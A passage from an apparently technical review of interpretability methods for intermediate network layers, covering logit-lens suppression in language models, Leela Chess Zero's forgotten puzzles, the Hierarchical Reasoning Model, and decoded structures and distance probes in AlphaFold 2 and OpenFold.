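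Datta and colleagues go further and claim that late layers suppress the correct count. They used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's chosen answer and the correct one, which widened in the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention and feed-forward parts added about 9 and 8 percentage points to the gap, and the previous layer's feed-forward part added about 4. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, almost all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the final feed-forward part. Larger and instruction-tuned versions followed a similar pattern.

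This curve doesn't establish suppression. It covers about 100 prompts, all of which the model got wrong, so the gap had to be positive at the last layer. If the lens gives every number a low probability in the early layers, the gap must start near zero and grow, even if the correct count never had a substantial probability. A model that always outputs "1" would produce such a curve by becoming more confident in "1". Patching experiments provide some independent evidence of suppression, since one attention head in Qwen's final layer consistently lowered the score of the correct answer.

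The probes, one for each letter, may also have done the counting themselves. We could conclude that a model had the right answer and dropped it only if its own output head favoured that answer at an intermediate layer.

### Chess moves found and dropped

Such evidence exists for Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela combines a search over possible moves with a neural network, and the studies here examine only the network. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a position in a sequence. Of its output heads, the policy head gives a probability for every legal move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning.

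In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) extended the logit lens to Leela's policy head. Leela normalises the running sum after every update, so they set the later layers' updates to zero but kept their normalisations. They then ran a tournament between the decoded layers, with each layer playing its top move. The table shows selected Elo ratings, counting layers from 0. A player rated 400 Elo points above its opponent scores about ten times as many game points.

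| Decoded after | Input | Layer 0 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 609 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rose through layer 5, barely changed through layer 10 and then climbed by more than 1,100 points in the last three layers. The steady improvement suggests a draft that gets better. The moves themselves suggest otherwise. The ranking of moves at intermediate layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, and the probabilities did not become more concentrated with depth. In one position where the winning move was a knight sacrifice, the preferred moves were first queen moves, then captures, then checks by layer 9, then a quiet rook move at layer 12, and finally the sacrifice. All the earlier choices lost. Each layer reflected a recognisable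 rule of thumb, and the next layers replaced it. (Some of the late gain in strength may come from format, as the head was trained only on the last layer.)

The network sometimes had the correct move at an intermediate layer but the wrong one at the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. They found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles under the same filters. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the network still had the correct move after the final layer's attention part and lost it in the last feed-forward part. The value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the one after the chosen move in 97.0% of them. The training target would have put almost all its weight on the correct move, so the network was not simply doing what its training rewarded.

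To see whether the network had calculated these moves, the researchers repeated the tests of *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). On puzzles that Leela solves, that study had found three kinds of evidence for look-ahead:

- Patching in the state from a slightly altered board did unusual damage at the squares where future moves land.
- Removing one link in the attention, from the first move's target square to the third move's, also had an unusually large effect.
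- A probe could predict the third move from the network's states.

All three results held for the forgotten puzzles, though the two interventions had somewhat smaller effects. The answer depends on the third move, an intermediate result that the output does not contain. This is strong evidence that the network works in stages.

Sandmann and colleagues attribute the final mistake to a learned preference for safe play. The correct move in a forgotten puzzle usually gave check or captured a piece, and 87.3% of these puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, however, the network chose a quiet move. Pushing the network's states away from concepts such as king safety recovered the correct move in 71.7% of forgotten puzzles.

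The look-ahead tests count against the possibility that intermediate layers found these moves without calculating, through a general preference for checks and captures. So does the survival of most solutions until the last feed-forward part. Such a preference would pick the solution to many sacrifice puzzles by default, and the solution would then seem to be lost when later layers weighed these moves more carefully. The steering result is less decisive, because pushing any player towards aggression should recover sacrifices. The recovery rate should be reported alongside the number of solved puzzles that the same push spoils.

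### One module applied many times

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM, is a small network from 2025 with about 27 million weights. It solves puzzles by applying the same module again and again to a hidden state z:

z_(i+1) = F(z_i, puzzle)

Each application is a segment, and a typical run has up to 16. During training, an output head converts the state after every segment into an answer, and each answer contributes to the loss. The intermediate answers therefore avoid the format problem of the logit lens. HRM solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, after training on variations of 1,000 examples. "Hierarchical Reasoning Model" presented the decoded intermediate states on mazes and Sudoku as a kind of search.

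Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined the same states and disagreed. Averaged over test puzzles, the loss fell smoothly from segment to segment, as expected under refinement. But on single puzzles, the loss dropped quickly at first, stayed flat for many segments, and then either fell suddenly to zero or never reached it.

Averaging explains the difference. Suppose there are 16 puzzles, each with a loss of 1 until the network solves it and 0 afterward, and the network solves one at each segment. The average loss falls by 1/16 at every segment, even though no single puzzle's loss falls gradually. The same could be true of the smooth averages for BERT and for the stages that Lad and colleagues propose. An average curve can't show whether a network refines its answers gradually or improves in sudden steps at different depths on different inputs.

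Ren and Liu also found false fixed points, which are states that the module leaves unchanged although the decoded answer is wrong. They describe these as local optima in the number of rule violations, where the network often gets stuck. HRM's training method assumes that a correct solution is a fixed point, but on very easy Sudokus, with one row or one cell missing, the network kept the correct answer in only about 75% of cases. It sometimes failed with a single empty cell. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

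The researchers conclude that HRM guesses a solution and stops at the first stable state it finds. If that is right, more guesses should help, so they ran the trained network on altered versions of each puzzle and combined the results with those of other trained versions of the model. Together with the new training data, these changes raised accuracy to 96.9%.

The improvement shows that a single run often ends in the wrong place, but "guessing" is too strong a word for this. A person or program that searches by changing one cell at a time to reduce rule violations also gets stuck in local optima, and restarting is the standard remedy. The state may also be doing useful work while the loss is flat, since the loss measures only the decoded answer, and if the network works in stages, that answer would stay poor until the last subproblem was done. Ren and Liu tracked the states in the plane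 of the two directions of greatest variation, which may miss movement in other directions. Altering the state during the flat stretch and checking whether the solution then arrives later or not at all would test whether useful work happens there.

The model's name may also be misleading. Its module has two parts that were meant to work at different speeds, one for slow planning and one for fast detail. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared it with a recurrent transformer of the same size that lacks this division. The simpler network solved between 25.4% and 51.4% of 500 held-out Sudokus, depending on the training checkpoint. Ren and Liu cite other studies that also found that the division is not the main source of HRM's performance. Repeating one module seems to matter more than the hierarchy, so the hierarchical design is poor evidence that the network solves its puzzles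 in hierarchical stages.

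## What did AlphaFold 2 show when every block was decoded into a structure?

HRM's output head is trained on the state after every segment, which lets researchers read its intermediate answers directly. AlphaFold 2's structure module was trained to read only the state at the end of the trunk, so Jumper and colleagues had to train new structure modules to decode the earlier blocks. They reported the results in one paragraph, one chart and four videos that accompanied the 2021 paper.

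### One structure module per block

The experiment had four steps:

1. They froze the trained network, so that the trunk could not adapt to the decoders.
2. For each of the 48 Evoformer blocks, they trained a separate structure module to turn the state after that block into a structure.
3. They ran the network on a protein for four passes and applied the matching module after every block, which gave 4 × 48 = 192 structures.
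4. They scored structures against the experimental one with GDT and joined them into videos.

The paper's Supplementary Information covers the method under the heading "Network probing details".

The only row of the MSA representation that a structure module receives is the input sequence's, so a block may hold evidence in the other rows that is not reflected in its decoded structure.

DeepMind had tried a simpler decoder first. *AlphaFold 2* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the slides from DeepMind's contest presentation, showed distograms from successive depths of the network for four proteins. A distogram can spread its probability over several distances for the same pair of residues, whereas a structure gives only one.

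A later experiment suggests why the original structure module would not have been enough. In *Protein Folding with Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Sanford, Sun and Mendl (2025) cut OpenFold's trunk to 24 blocks and predicted the structures of three proteins. These structures were less organised and had lower confidence scores than those from a small imitation of the trunk that they had trained on a single graphics processor. They mention no retraining of the structure module, so the experiment is roughly a logit lens for proteins and has the same ambiguity. The fold may be unfinished at block 24, or the module may be unable to decode it there.

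### Four proteins from the contest

The videos cover four proteins from the 2020 contest, three of which have more than one domain. A domain is a part of a protein that folds into its own compact unit. Packing is how domains sit against each other.

| Target | Protein | Size | Decoded structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1024 | LmrP, a transporter | 408 residues, two domains | Both domains fold early, and their packing changes for longer |
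| T1064 | ORF8 of SARS-CoV-2 | 106 residues, one domain | The fold changes several times and settles near the end |
| T1044 | RNA polymerase of a virus that infects bacteria | 2,180 residues, many domains | Some domains fold quickly, others much later |
| T1091 | Not named in the paper | 863 residues, several domains | Domains fold early, and their packing changes throughout |

The accuracy chart covers only LmrP and ORF8. Both LmrP domains reach the correct structure early in the network. ORF8 is a quarter of LmrP's size, but its structure changes repeatedly and needs nearly the full depth. DeepMind's contest prediction for ORF8 scored 87.0 GDT, good but below the contest median.

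The chart scores each domain separately, so it can't show whether LmrP's two domains are positioned correctly relative to each other. Jumper and colleagues write that the network finds LmrP's final structure within the first few layers, but also that the packing of the domains keeps changing for longer. These statements are consistent because the first is about the shape of each domain.

LmrP can also have more than one correct packing, because transporters of its family switch between a shape open to the inside of the cell and one open to the outside. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14*, report that their first five predictions were almost identical, with pairwise TM-scores above 0.99. Yet the distogram indicated contacts between the domains that were missing from the predicted structure, which the researchers took as a possible sign of the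 other shape. The long adjustment in the video may partly reflect this ambiguity.

Jumper and colleagues chose the four proteins to demonstrate "a clear iterative building process" across sizes and difficulties, so they are not a random sample. DeepMind (2021) said in its announcement that the network typically forms a hypothesis in the first few layers and then refines it over many more, but published accuracy curves for only three domains. Jumper and colleagues also evaluated the finished network on 87 contest domains. The block at which each of these came close to its final score would show how typical LmrP and ORF8 are.

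### Is each structure the network's belief?

Jumper and colleagues describe each intermediate structure as "the belief of the network of the most likely structure at that block". This is a stronger claim than saying that a trained module can predict a structure from the block's state.

The structure module places every residue even when the trunk's state is vague, so a complete structure decoded from an early block is not evidence that the trunk already holds a complete hypothesis. That evidence has to come from the structure's accuracy, which for LmrP was high within a few blocks.

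The decoder may also improve the structure itself. Each structure module refines its positions over eight rounds, using attention that takes the current three-dimensional positions into account. Removing this mechanism alone lowered accuracy only slightly, but removing it along with recycling lowered accuracy considerably. *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*, a 2021 blog post by one of the paper's reviewers, concludes that these eight rounds are far more efficient than trunk blocks, at least for late refinement. The size of the effect is open to dispute, since the reviewer sees almost no loss from removing recycling alone, while Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy. Either way, a module trained on block 10 could do some of what the trunk does in later blocks, which would make the structure seem to appear too early.

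This concern applies more to LmrP than to ORF8. A search found 88 good templates for LmrP, which are known structures of related proteins that cover both of its domains. A decoder that learned from similar proteins might need only enough information to recognise the family. ORF8 has few known relatives, and its early structures were wrong. All 48 modules have the same design, so differences in decoder strength are unlikely to explain why ORF8's late structures are so much better. The improvement with depth has to come mainly from the trunk, even if the accuracy at any one block depends partly on the decoder.

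"Most likely" is also doubtful. AlphaFold 2's main loss penalises the distance between each atom's predicted and true positions, up to a cap. If the decoders use this loss, they learn to make the expected error small, which is not the same as choosing the most probable structure. Suppose that the evidence places an atom at one of three points along a line:

| Position | Probability | Expected error if the decoder chooses it |
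|---|---|---|
| 0 Å | 0.40 | 0.25 × 4 + 0.35 × 8 = 3.8 Å |
| 4 Å | 0.25 | 0.40 × 4 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.0 Å |
| 8 Å | 0.35 | 0.40 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.2 Å |

The best choice is 4 Å, the least likely of the three distances. An intermediate structure may therefore be a compromise between several possibilities, none of which the state strongly supports. A distogram from the same block would show them separately.

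A belief should also affect what the network computes next. The frozen-trunk experiment can't test this, because no later block receives the decoded structures.

### Smooth trajectories

After the first few blocks, the trajectories are surprisingly smooth. Jumper and colleagues infer that AlphaFold 2 makes constant small improvements until it can no longer improve the structure.

Some of this smoothness comes from the residual connections, which keep neighbouring states similar whatever the network computes. The result is a little more informative because the decoders were trained separately. They could have turned similar states into different structures, but the smooth videos suggest that they mostly agree. Smooth change still doesn't show that every block does the same kind of refinement.

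Sanford and colleagues tried to replace all 48 blocks with one rule, applied continuously over depth:

dh/dt = f(h, t)

Here h is the state, t is the position along the trunk, and f is a simplified Evoformer block whose influence varies with t. An ordinary residual block corresponds to one step of this process. They trained the rule on states saved from OpenFold, first on intermediate blocks for 80 proteins and then on the trunk's input and output for a larger set. The resulting structures usually had their alpha helices in the right places but were often wrong in the loops and overall packing, especially for large or complex folds.

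A single rule that matched OpenFold's accuracy would have been good evidence that the blocks repeat one operation. The partial failure is hard to interpret because the researchers left out triangle attention and trained for only 17.5 hours on one graphics processor. A larger version might do better, or the blocks might do different jobs.

### What recycling adds to the trajectory

The 192 structures come from four passes through the same 48 trunk blocks. Because of recycling, the input to block 1 of the second pass includes the first pass's final prediction. An accurate 49th structure therefore shows that the network can preserve an answer, and only the first pass can show how early it finds a fold.

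The accuracy curve for ORF8 runs over all four passes, so "nearly the full depth" appears to mean most of the 192 blocks. If so, the same weights must have taken part both in rearranging the fold and in settling it. This is evidence against blocks having fixed roles, such as blocks 1 to 10 always finding the contacts and blocks 40 to 48 always refining the geometry. What a block does seems to depend on how good its input structure already is.

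*The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* explains that training encourages this flexibility. Some training examples come with a template that is close to the right answer, and others have none. The number of passes also varies at random, so the first block may receive raw inputs or a nearly finished structure. The trunk has to improve a good structure without spoiling it, and build one when there is nothing to improve. Because the loss applies after a randomly chosen pass, the network also learns to be right after few passes. Training does not directly teach block 20 to be right partway through a pass.

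The decoders can be checked at the end of each pass (blocks 48, 96, 144 and 192), where the network's own structure module can produce a structure without further training. If the new module for block 48 gives the same structures as the original, its training has added little. Disagreement would cast doubt on all the new modules, though agreement at the last block would not validate the module for block 5.

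### Why ORF8 takes longer

AlphaFold 2 runs the same number of blocks for every protein, but the decoded structure of ORF8 stops changing later than those of some other proteins.

The alignments may explain this difference. LmrP had 5,702 aligned sequences, while ORF8 had only 19, plus five more after a manual search, and accuracy usually drops below about 30. ORF8 also has about nine beta strands, according to earlier research, and pairing strands correctly requires information about residues far apart in the sequence. Length doesn't explain the difference, since LmrP is almost four times as long as ORF8.

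In a blog post, the reviewer suggests that AlphaFold 2 works in two ways. With a deep alignment, a single block may be enough to infer the structure from correlated mutations. With a shallow one, later blocks and the structure module have to fold the protein using general knowledge of protein physics. As support, the reviewer cites the finding that removing recycling and the geometric attention mechanism does the most damage when alignments are shallow. This is plausible, but the finding shows only that proteins with shallow alignments need more refinement, not what knowledge the later blocks use.

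LmrP's templates could also explain its quick start. When DeepMind's researchers gave the network only templates with the alternative packing, its prediction changed little. It produced the alternative packing once they removed the alignment, and still did after they restored 30 of the alignment's sequences. The alignment therefore seems to have determined how the domains packed. The templates could still have supplied the shape of each domain, because the domains would have much the same shape in templates for either packing. Some of AlphaFold 2's five trained models don't use templates, and the paper's main text doesn't state which model the researchers decoded.

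Comparing two different proteins can't separate these explanations. A cleaner test would be to decode LmrP without templates, using alignments of 5,702, 300 and 30 sequences. If alignment depth determines how early the structure forms, the correct domains should appear at later blocks as the alignment shrinks. T1044 could provide a second test, because the number of aligned sequences varies along its chain and some of its domains fold much later than others. Jumper and colleagues do not report whether the late-folding domains are the ones with few aligned sequences.

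ORF8's trajectory would also need repeating, because AlphaFold 2 samples the alignment at random and its predictions can differ between runs, especially when its confidence is low. During the contest, repeated runs of an experimental version on ORF8 gave predictions that varied widely in confidence. One trajectory can't show whether the network passes through the same wrong structures every time, or whether it reaches the right one at a similar depth.

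### A draft that the network revises

In the older methods, a separate program built the structure and could not revise the predicted distances. If AlphaFold 2's trunk worked the same way, its contacts would be final early on, and the later blocks would only arrange the chain to fit them.

ORF8 is evidence against this. Jumper and colleagues write that the network "searches and rearranges secondary structure elements for many layers". Moving a beta strand to a new partner changes which residues are in contact, so the network was still changing its contacts long after the decoders first produced a structure. The contest slides describe this as an aim of the design, in which the network learns which residues are close together while already using its current estimate to direct the computation.

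LmrP fits the same account but needed less revision. Its domains were accurate from the start, and the network then adjusted their packing. The two proteins support the view that the network forms a rough structure early and then revises it, with more revision for harder proteins. They are also evidence against the network settling one kind of information for the whole protein before starting on the next. In T1044, for example, some domains had folded while others had not.

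The evidence doesn't show that AlphaFold 2 "searches" for a structure. A search generates alternatives and compares them, but a state that changes as evidence accumulates would also pass through several wrong structures without comparing any. Researchers could test for a search by pushing ORF8's state towards one of the abandoned folds at a late block and checking whether the network returns to its original answer. A return would show that the final fold is stable, but not that the network had compared it with the others.

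Most of the intermediate shapes are also physically unrealistic. In the video of T1091, parts of the chain stretch into long strings while the domains move. So the order of the decoded structures can't be taken as a folding pathway without separate evidence.

### Later work

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment or released the 48 structure modules. OpenFold makes a repeat feasible. One run of the trunk produces the states for all 48 blocks, and with the trunk frozen, only the small structure modules need training. A repeat could add a decoder for the trunk's input, before block 1, to show how much of LmrP's early structure the trunk contributed.

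Researchers have mostly turned to other decoders and to interventions. *Model Card for Boltz-1 SAEs* accompanies a public set of sparse autoencoders for all 48 layers of Boltz-1's trunk, covering only the first pass. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, so it can help identify what a layer represents but does not produce a structure. Khire and colleagues used distance probes on OpenFold. *Mechanisms of AI Protein Folding in ESMFold* (2026) reports about 2,000 experiments on ESMFold, which works from a single sequence without an alignment. The experiments moved parts of the state from one protein's run into another's at each block and checked whether the final structure changed.

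## In what order do a protein's distances become readable?

The structure modules that decoded AlphaFold 2's blocks may themselves have supplied part of the early structures. Khire and colleagues decoded OpenFold with weaker probes that predict one distance at a time, then checked whether the predicted distances could all belong to the same object.

### One pair of residues at a time

They ran OpenFold once on each of 552 proteins, with recycling off, and saved the pair representation after each of the 48 blocks. They number the layers from 0 to 47, so layer 0 is the state after the first block. For residues i and j, the pair representation holds two vectors, one for (i, j) and one for (j, i). The probes received both vectors and predicted the C-alpha distance between the two residues in OpenFold's final structure. The target is therefore the same at every layer and, as with the tuned lens,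 is the model's final prediction, which may be wrong.

| Probe | What the researchers fitted at each layer | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Shared linear | One set of weights for all proteins | Proteins left out of training |
| Gated linear | Separate weights for each of six ranges of separation along the chain, from 1 residue to 50 or more | Proteins left out of training |
| Per-protein linear | Separate weights for each protein | Other residue pairs from the same protein |
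| XGBoost | 700 small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it | Proteins left out of training |

The per-protein probe has the easiest test, because its held-out distances are close to ones it trained on. Neighbouring C-alphas are about 3.8 Å apart, so if the probe trains on the distance between residues 10 and 80, the distance between residues 10 and 81 can differ from it by at most that much. The shared linear probe is the most informative, because it has to work on proteins it wasn't trained on and can do little computation of its own.

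None of the probes uses other pairs or the MSA representation. Khire and colleagues point out that the trunk may spread structural information across many pairs, and a probe limited to one pair would miss it.

### Two periods of improvement

For the shared linear probe, the average R² within a protein was 0.50 at layer 0 and 0.83 at layer 18. It barely changed between layers 18 and 33, where it was 0.84, then rose to 0.93 at layer 47. The per-protein and XGBoost probes went through the same three phases at about the same layers.

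The 0.50 at layer 0 probably overstates how much the first block has computed. OpenFold writes each pair's separation along the chain into the pair representation before block 1, and separation alone carries a good deal of information about distance. For example, residues ten places apart can't be more than 38 Å from each other. A probe given only the separation would show how much of the 0.50 separation explains.

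Khire and colleagues also measured the average error in ångströms for pairs at different true distances:

| True distance | Layers 1 to 20 | Layers 20 to 30 | Layers 30 to 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 Å | Error falls | Rises for three of the four probes | Error falls |
| 5–10 Å | Error falls | Rises for all four | Error falls |
| 10–40 Å | Error falls | Roughly flat | Error falls |
| 40 Å or more | Error falls | Rises slightly for three, no clear change for XGBoost | Error falls |

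Errors fall at all ranges during the same layers, so the network does not seem to settle short distances before long ones. Distances of 5–10 Å became harder to read in layers 20 to 30, during the plateau in R². This loss hardly changes R² because R² depends on squared errors and long distances account for most of the variation. The 5–10 Å range contains many of the pairs that define helices and strands, including the facing residues of a hairpin, which are about 5.5 Å apart.

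### From distances to a shape

A table of predicted distances is hard to judge by eye, so the researchers converted each table into three-dimensional coordinates with classical multidimensional scaling. *Euclidean Distance Matrices* (Dokmanić, Parhizkar and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the method with train times between five Swiss cities. Using the times as distances produces a map that closely matches the real one, even though trains differ in speed and tracks are not straight.

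The method has four steps:

1. Square every distance in the table.
2. From each squared distance, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, add the average of the whole table, and multiply by −½. If the distances come from real points, the result is a table of dot products between the points' positions, measured from their common centre.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of this new table. Each eigenvector gives every point a position along one axis, and its eigenvalue measures how widely the points spread along that axis.
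4. Keep the three largest positive eigenvalues and multiply each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. Every point now has three coordinates.

Take three points on a line, with distances 1, 4 and 5. Step 2 gives the table

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| Point 2 | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Point 3 | −6 | −3 | 9 |

Its only non-zero eigenvalue is 14, and the coordinates come out as −2, −1 and 3, which are the right distances apart.

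Now suppose a probe reads the longest distance as 6. No three points can be 1, 4 and 6 apart. The table then has two non-zero eigenvalues, 18.97 and −1.30, and a negative eigenvalue has no real square root. *Universal optimality of the double-centred matrix under unitarily invariant norms* (de las Heras Santos, Falcó and Muñoz Almaraz, 2026) describes the usual procedure, which discards negative eigenvalues and accepts an approximation. Here it returns points that are 1.84, 4.17 and 6.01 apart. The method therefore always produces a possible shape, even from impossible distances, and in this example the shortest distance changes the most.

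A shape and its mirror image have the same distances, so Khire and colleagues scored both against OpenFold's final structure and kept the better match.

For all four probes, the average TM-score was above 0.4 in the earliest layers. It passed 0.5 by layer 9 and 0.7 by layer 18, then followed the same plateau and late rise as R². According to *How a Spatial Arrangement of Secondary Structure Elements Is Dispersed*, scores below 0.17 correspond to random similarity, so even the earliest shapes resemble the final ones. These scores are stronger evidence than structures from a retrained structure module that the trunk holds a rough fold early on, because a linear probe contributes less of its own.

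Some of the decoded shape's accuracy comes from the scaling step, however. A protein of 200 residues has 19,900 distances but only 600 coordinates, so errors in individual distances partly cancel when scaling fits one shape to all of them. The decoded shape at layer 9 may therefore be more accurate than any shape the trunk itself has computed by that point.

### Triangles that cannot close

Multidimensional scaling hides contradictions between distances, so the researchers looked for them before scaling. For every set of three residues, they checked whether the longest decoded side was greater than the sum of the other two, which would violate the triangle inequality. For example, if the decoded sides are 4, 5 and 12 Å, the longest exceeds the 9 Å limit by 3 Å.

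A 3 Å excess matters more in a small triangle than in a large one, so they divided it by the root mean square of the triangle's sides in OpenFold's final structure. If those sides are 4, 5 and 8 Å, the calculation is

√((4² + 5² + 8²)/3) = √35 ≈ 5.9 Å

and the normalised violation is 3/5.9, or 0.51. A triangle that obeys the inequality counts as zero. The researchers averaged this value over all triangles in a protein, which number 1,313,400 for 200 residues, and then over proteins.

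This average peaked between layers 6 and 10, fell to a low at layers 20 to 22, peaked again between layers 30 and 34, and then declined. All four probes showed this pattern, though it was much weaker for XGBoost. A layer counted as a peak only if its average was higher than that of each of the five layers on either side, and as a trough only if it was lower. All 14 peaks and troughs that met this rule also passed paired tests across the 552 proteins, after a correction for 3,952 tests. Two of the 14 were extra turning points for the shared linear probe, at layers 36 and 40, so its late decline was not smooth.

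Violations of the triangle inequality rose in the first few layers, but so did R², so the rise need not mean that the network got worse. A probe that predicted 20 Å for every pair would have no violations and an R² of 0. As information arrives, the probe starts to predict short distances for some pairs. If it predicts 5 Å between i and j and between j and k, but still predicts 20 Å between i and k, it violates the triangle inequality by 10 Å even though two of the three predictions have improved.

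The rise in violations in the middle of the network is different, because R² fell for every probe between layers 25 and 30. A change of format may explain part of this. XGBoost, the only nonlinear decoder, showed just a modest rise in violations between layers 20 and 30, which suggests that some of the information remained in a form that linear probes could not read.

Fewer violations also don't guarantee that the distances describe a real object. Suppose three residues are each 10 Å from one another and all 5 Å from a fourth. Every triangle satisfies the inequality, but the fourth residue would have to be at the midpoint of all three sides, which is impossible. The complete test uses step 2 of the scaling method. As de las Heras Santos and colleagues explain, a table of distances comes from real points only if the table of dot products has no negative eigenvalues. For points in three dimensions,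 at most three eigenvalues can be positive.

### Shuffling the errors

Errors in the decoded distances can be enough to violate the triangle inequality. To find out how many violations the errors would cause if they were unrelated to one another, Khire and colleagues built two null models. They sorted the pairs in each protein into ten bins by true distance. One null model replaced each error with a random draw from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the errors in its bin. The other shuffled the actual errors among the pairs in a bin. In both cases they added the new errors to the true distances and measured the violations again.

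The real decoded distances had far fewer violations than either null model, at every layer and for every probe. The gap shrank with finer bins for the shared linear probe but did not disappear. The probes' errors must therefore be related in a way that keeps triangles possible. Suppose the true sides are 4, 5 and 8 Å and the probe places one residue too far away, adding 4 Å to both of its distances. The sides become 4, 9 and 12 Å, which still form a triangle. Adding 4 Å to the longest side alone gives 4, 5 and 12 Å, which cannot form a triangle.

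This coherence could have a fairly trivial source. Suppose the probe could read only how far apart two residues are along the chain, and its predicted distance grew with that separation, but more and more slowly. These predictions could be very inaccurate, yet they would never violate the triangle inequality, because the predicted distances for two steps along the chain always add up to at least the predicted distance for the whole stretch. Shuffling their errors would produce many violations. The gap in early layers is therefore weak evidence that the network has made its distances consistent with one another.

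The null models are a bigger problem for the two rises and falls. The errors in these models had no geometric relation to one another, but their violations followed similar trends across the layers. The size of the probes' errors at each distance may therefore be enough to produce the pattern. Khire and colleagues accept that this leaves it unclear whether the trend reflects deliberate refinement of geometry.

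The ratio of real to null violations would be a better measure. If the real average fell from 0.04 to 0.02 while the null average fell from 0.10 to 0.05, smaller errors would explain the whole improvement. A fall in the ratio would show that the distances had also become more consistent for a given amount of error.

### Skipping parts of each block

The researchers next removed components to see which ones the final structure depends on. They chose three:

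- The Pair Transition is a small feed-forward network that processes each pair's vector separately.
- The MSA Transition does the same for each entry of the MSA representation.
- The triangle operations are the two kinds of triangle attention and the triangle multiplicative update, which the researchers skipped together.

Skipping a component means leaving its update out of the running sum while everything else in the block runs normally. In the forward series, the researchers skipped a component in layer 0, then in layers 0 and 1, and so on until they had skipped it in every layer. In the reverse series, they started from layer 47 and worked backwards. At each step they ran a full prediction for each protein, about 159,000 predictions in total, and compared the final structure with the experimental one.

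In the forward series, the TM-score fell by about 0.7 as the stretch without the Pair Transition grew to cover layers 10 to 20. Removing the triangle operations caused a sudden fall when the stretch reached about layer 30. In the reverse series, removing the MSA Transition caused a large fall once the stretch extended back into the middle layers.

Khire and colleagues interpret these results as showing where each component becomes essential. But a cumulative ablation can point to a layer that is not special. Suppose that OpenFold needs the Pair Transition in any 30 of its 48 blocks. The forward series would fail when the skipped stretch reached layer 18, and the reverse series would fail at layer 29, each leaving 29 blocks with the component. If a single layer did an irreplaceable job, both series would fail when they reached that layer. Skipping the component in short stretches, while keeping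 it in the blocks on both sides, would better distinguish these cases.

The triangle result is surprising because the network seems to work without triangle operations until they are missing from nearly two thirds of its blocks. Later blocks can apparently make up for much of the loss. The experiment can't show which of the triangle operations matters. Pairmixer, a simplified trunk introduced in *Triangle Multiplication Is All You Need For Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2025), keeps triangle multiplication and drops triangle attention. But Pairmixer could adapt during training, whereas Khire and colleagues removed components from a network that had learned to rely on them.

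### Match and correct

The researchers propose, based on the timing of these results, that the trunk repeats a two-part cycle. In the "match" part, computations on the MSA representation bring in evolutionary evidence. In the "correct" part, computations on the pair representation make the distances consistent with each other. New evidence might disturb distances that already agreed, which would explain why violations rise before they fall.

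| Approximate layers | Triangle violations | R² | Ablation result at about the same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 | Rise | Rises | None that singles out these layers |
| 8 to 21 | Fall | Rises, then levels off | Pair Transition, forward |
| 21 to 32 | Rise | Flat, with a dip at 25 to 30 | MSA Transition, reverse |
| 32 to 47 | Fall | Rises | Triangle operations, forward |

The hypothesis fits the middle and late layers best. The MSA Transition seems to matter while distances are getting no easier to read, as we would expect if the network were processing evolutionary evidence that had not yet reached the pair representation. This also refines the conjecture by Jumper and colleagues that the alignment is needed to find a rough shape but not to refine it, since the evidence suggests that work on the MSA representation still matters well after a rough fold is readable. Another explanation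 is that skipping the MSA Transition could damage the final structure without affecting any distance in the pair representation, because the structure module also uses the MSA row for the input sequence.

The early cycle has less support. For layers 8 to 21, the hypothesis relies on the Pair Transition, which handles one pair at a time and so can't compare the three sides of a triangle. It could still reduce violations by making each distance more accurate, or by using information that triangle operations had already written into the pair's vector. The first possibility needs no geometric correction and is consistent with the null models, in which violations fall only because errors get smaller.

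The ablations measured only the accuracy of the final structure, so they don't show whether any component reduces violations. Khire and colleagues leave that question to future work. A direct test would skip the triangle operations from layer 32 onwards, decode the distances again and check whether violations still decline. It would also require retraining the probes and rebuilding the null models for the altered network.

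Linear probes recover a rough fold within about ten blocks, gain little accuracy in the middle of the trunk, and become considerably more accurate in the last third. The available results do not establish whether the network alternates between evolutionary evidence and geometry.

### Easy proteins, averages and one model

The 552 proteins came from CAMEO, a continuous benchmark based on newly solved structures, and ECOD, a classification of protein domains. The set includes only proteins for which OpenFold's prediction scored above 0.7 against the experimental structure. This avoids studying how the network arrives at a wrong answer, but it means the results don't apply to proteins on which OpenFold fails.

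The averages could hide differences even among the proteins that remained. AlphaFold 2 made good final predictions for both LmrP and ORF8, but it reached them in very different ways. Suppose that three quarters of the proteins rose from an R² of 0.50 to 0.95 by layer 18, while the others stayed at 0.50 until layer 33 and then rose to 0.87 by layer 47. The average would be 0.50 at layer 0, 0.84 at layers 18 and 33, and 0.93 at layer 47. This almost exactly matches the reported curve, although no protein in the example goes through three phases.

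Averaging curves that never fall can't produce the fall in R² between layers 25 and 30, so the distances in at least some proteins must have become harder to read in those layers. The study's supplement plots a separate curve for each protein. Sorting these curves by alignment depth would show whether proteins with few related sequences account for most of the late rise.

With recycling off, the study also covers only the first pass, and the order of events in later passes could be quite different.

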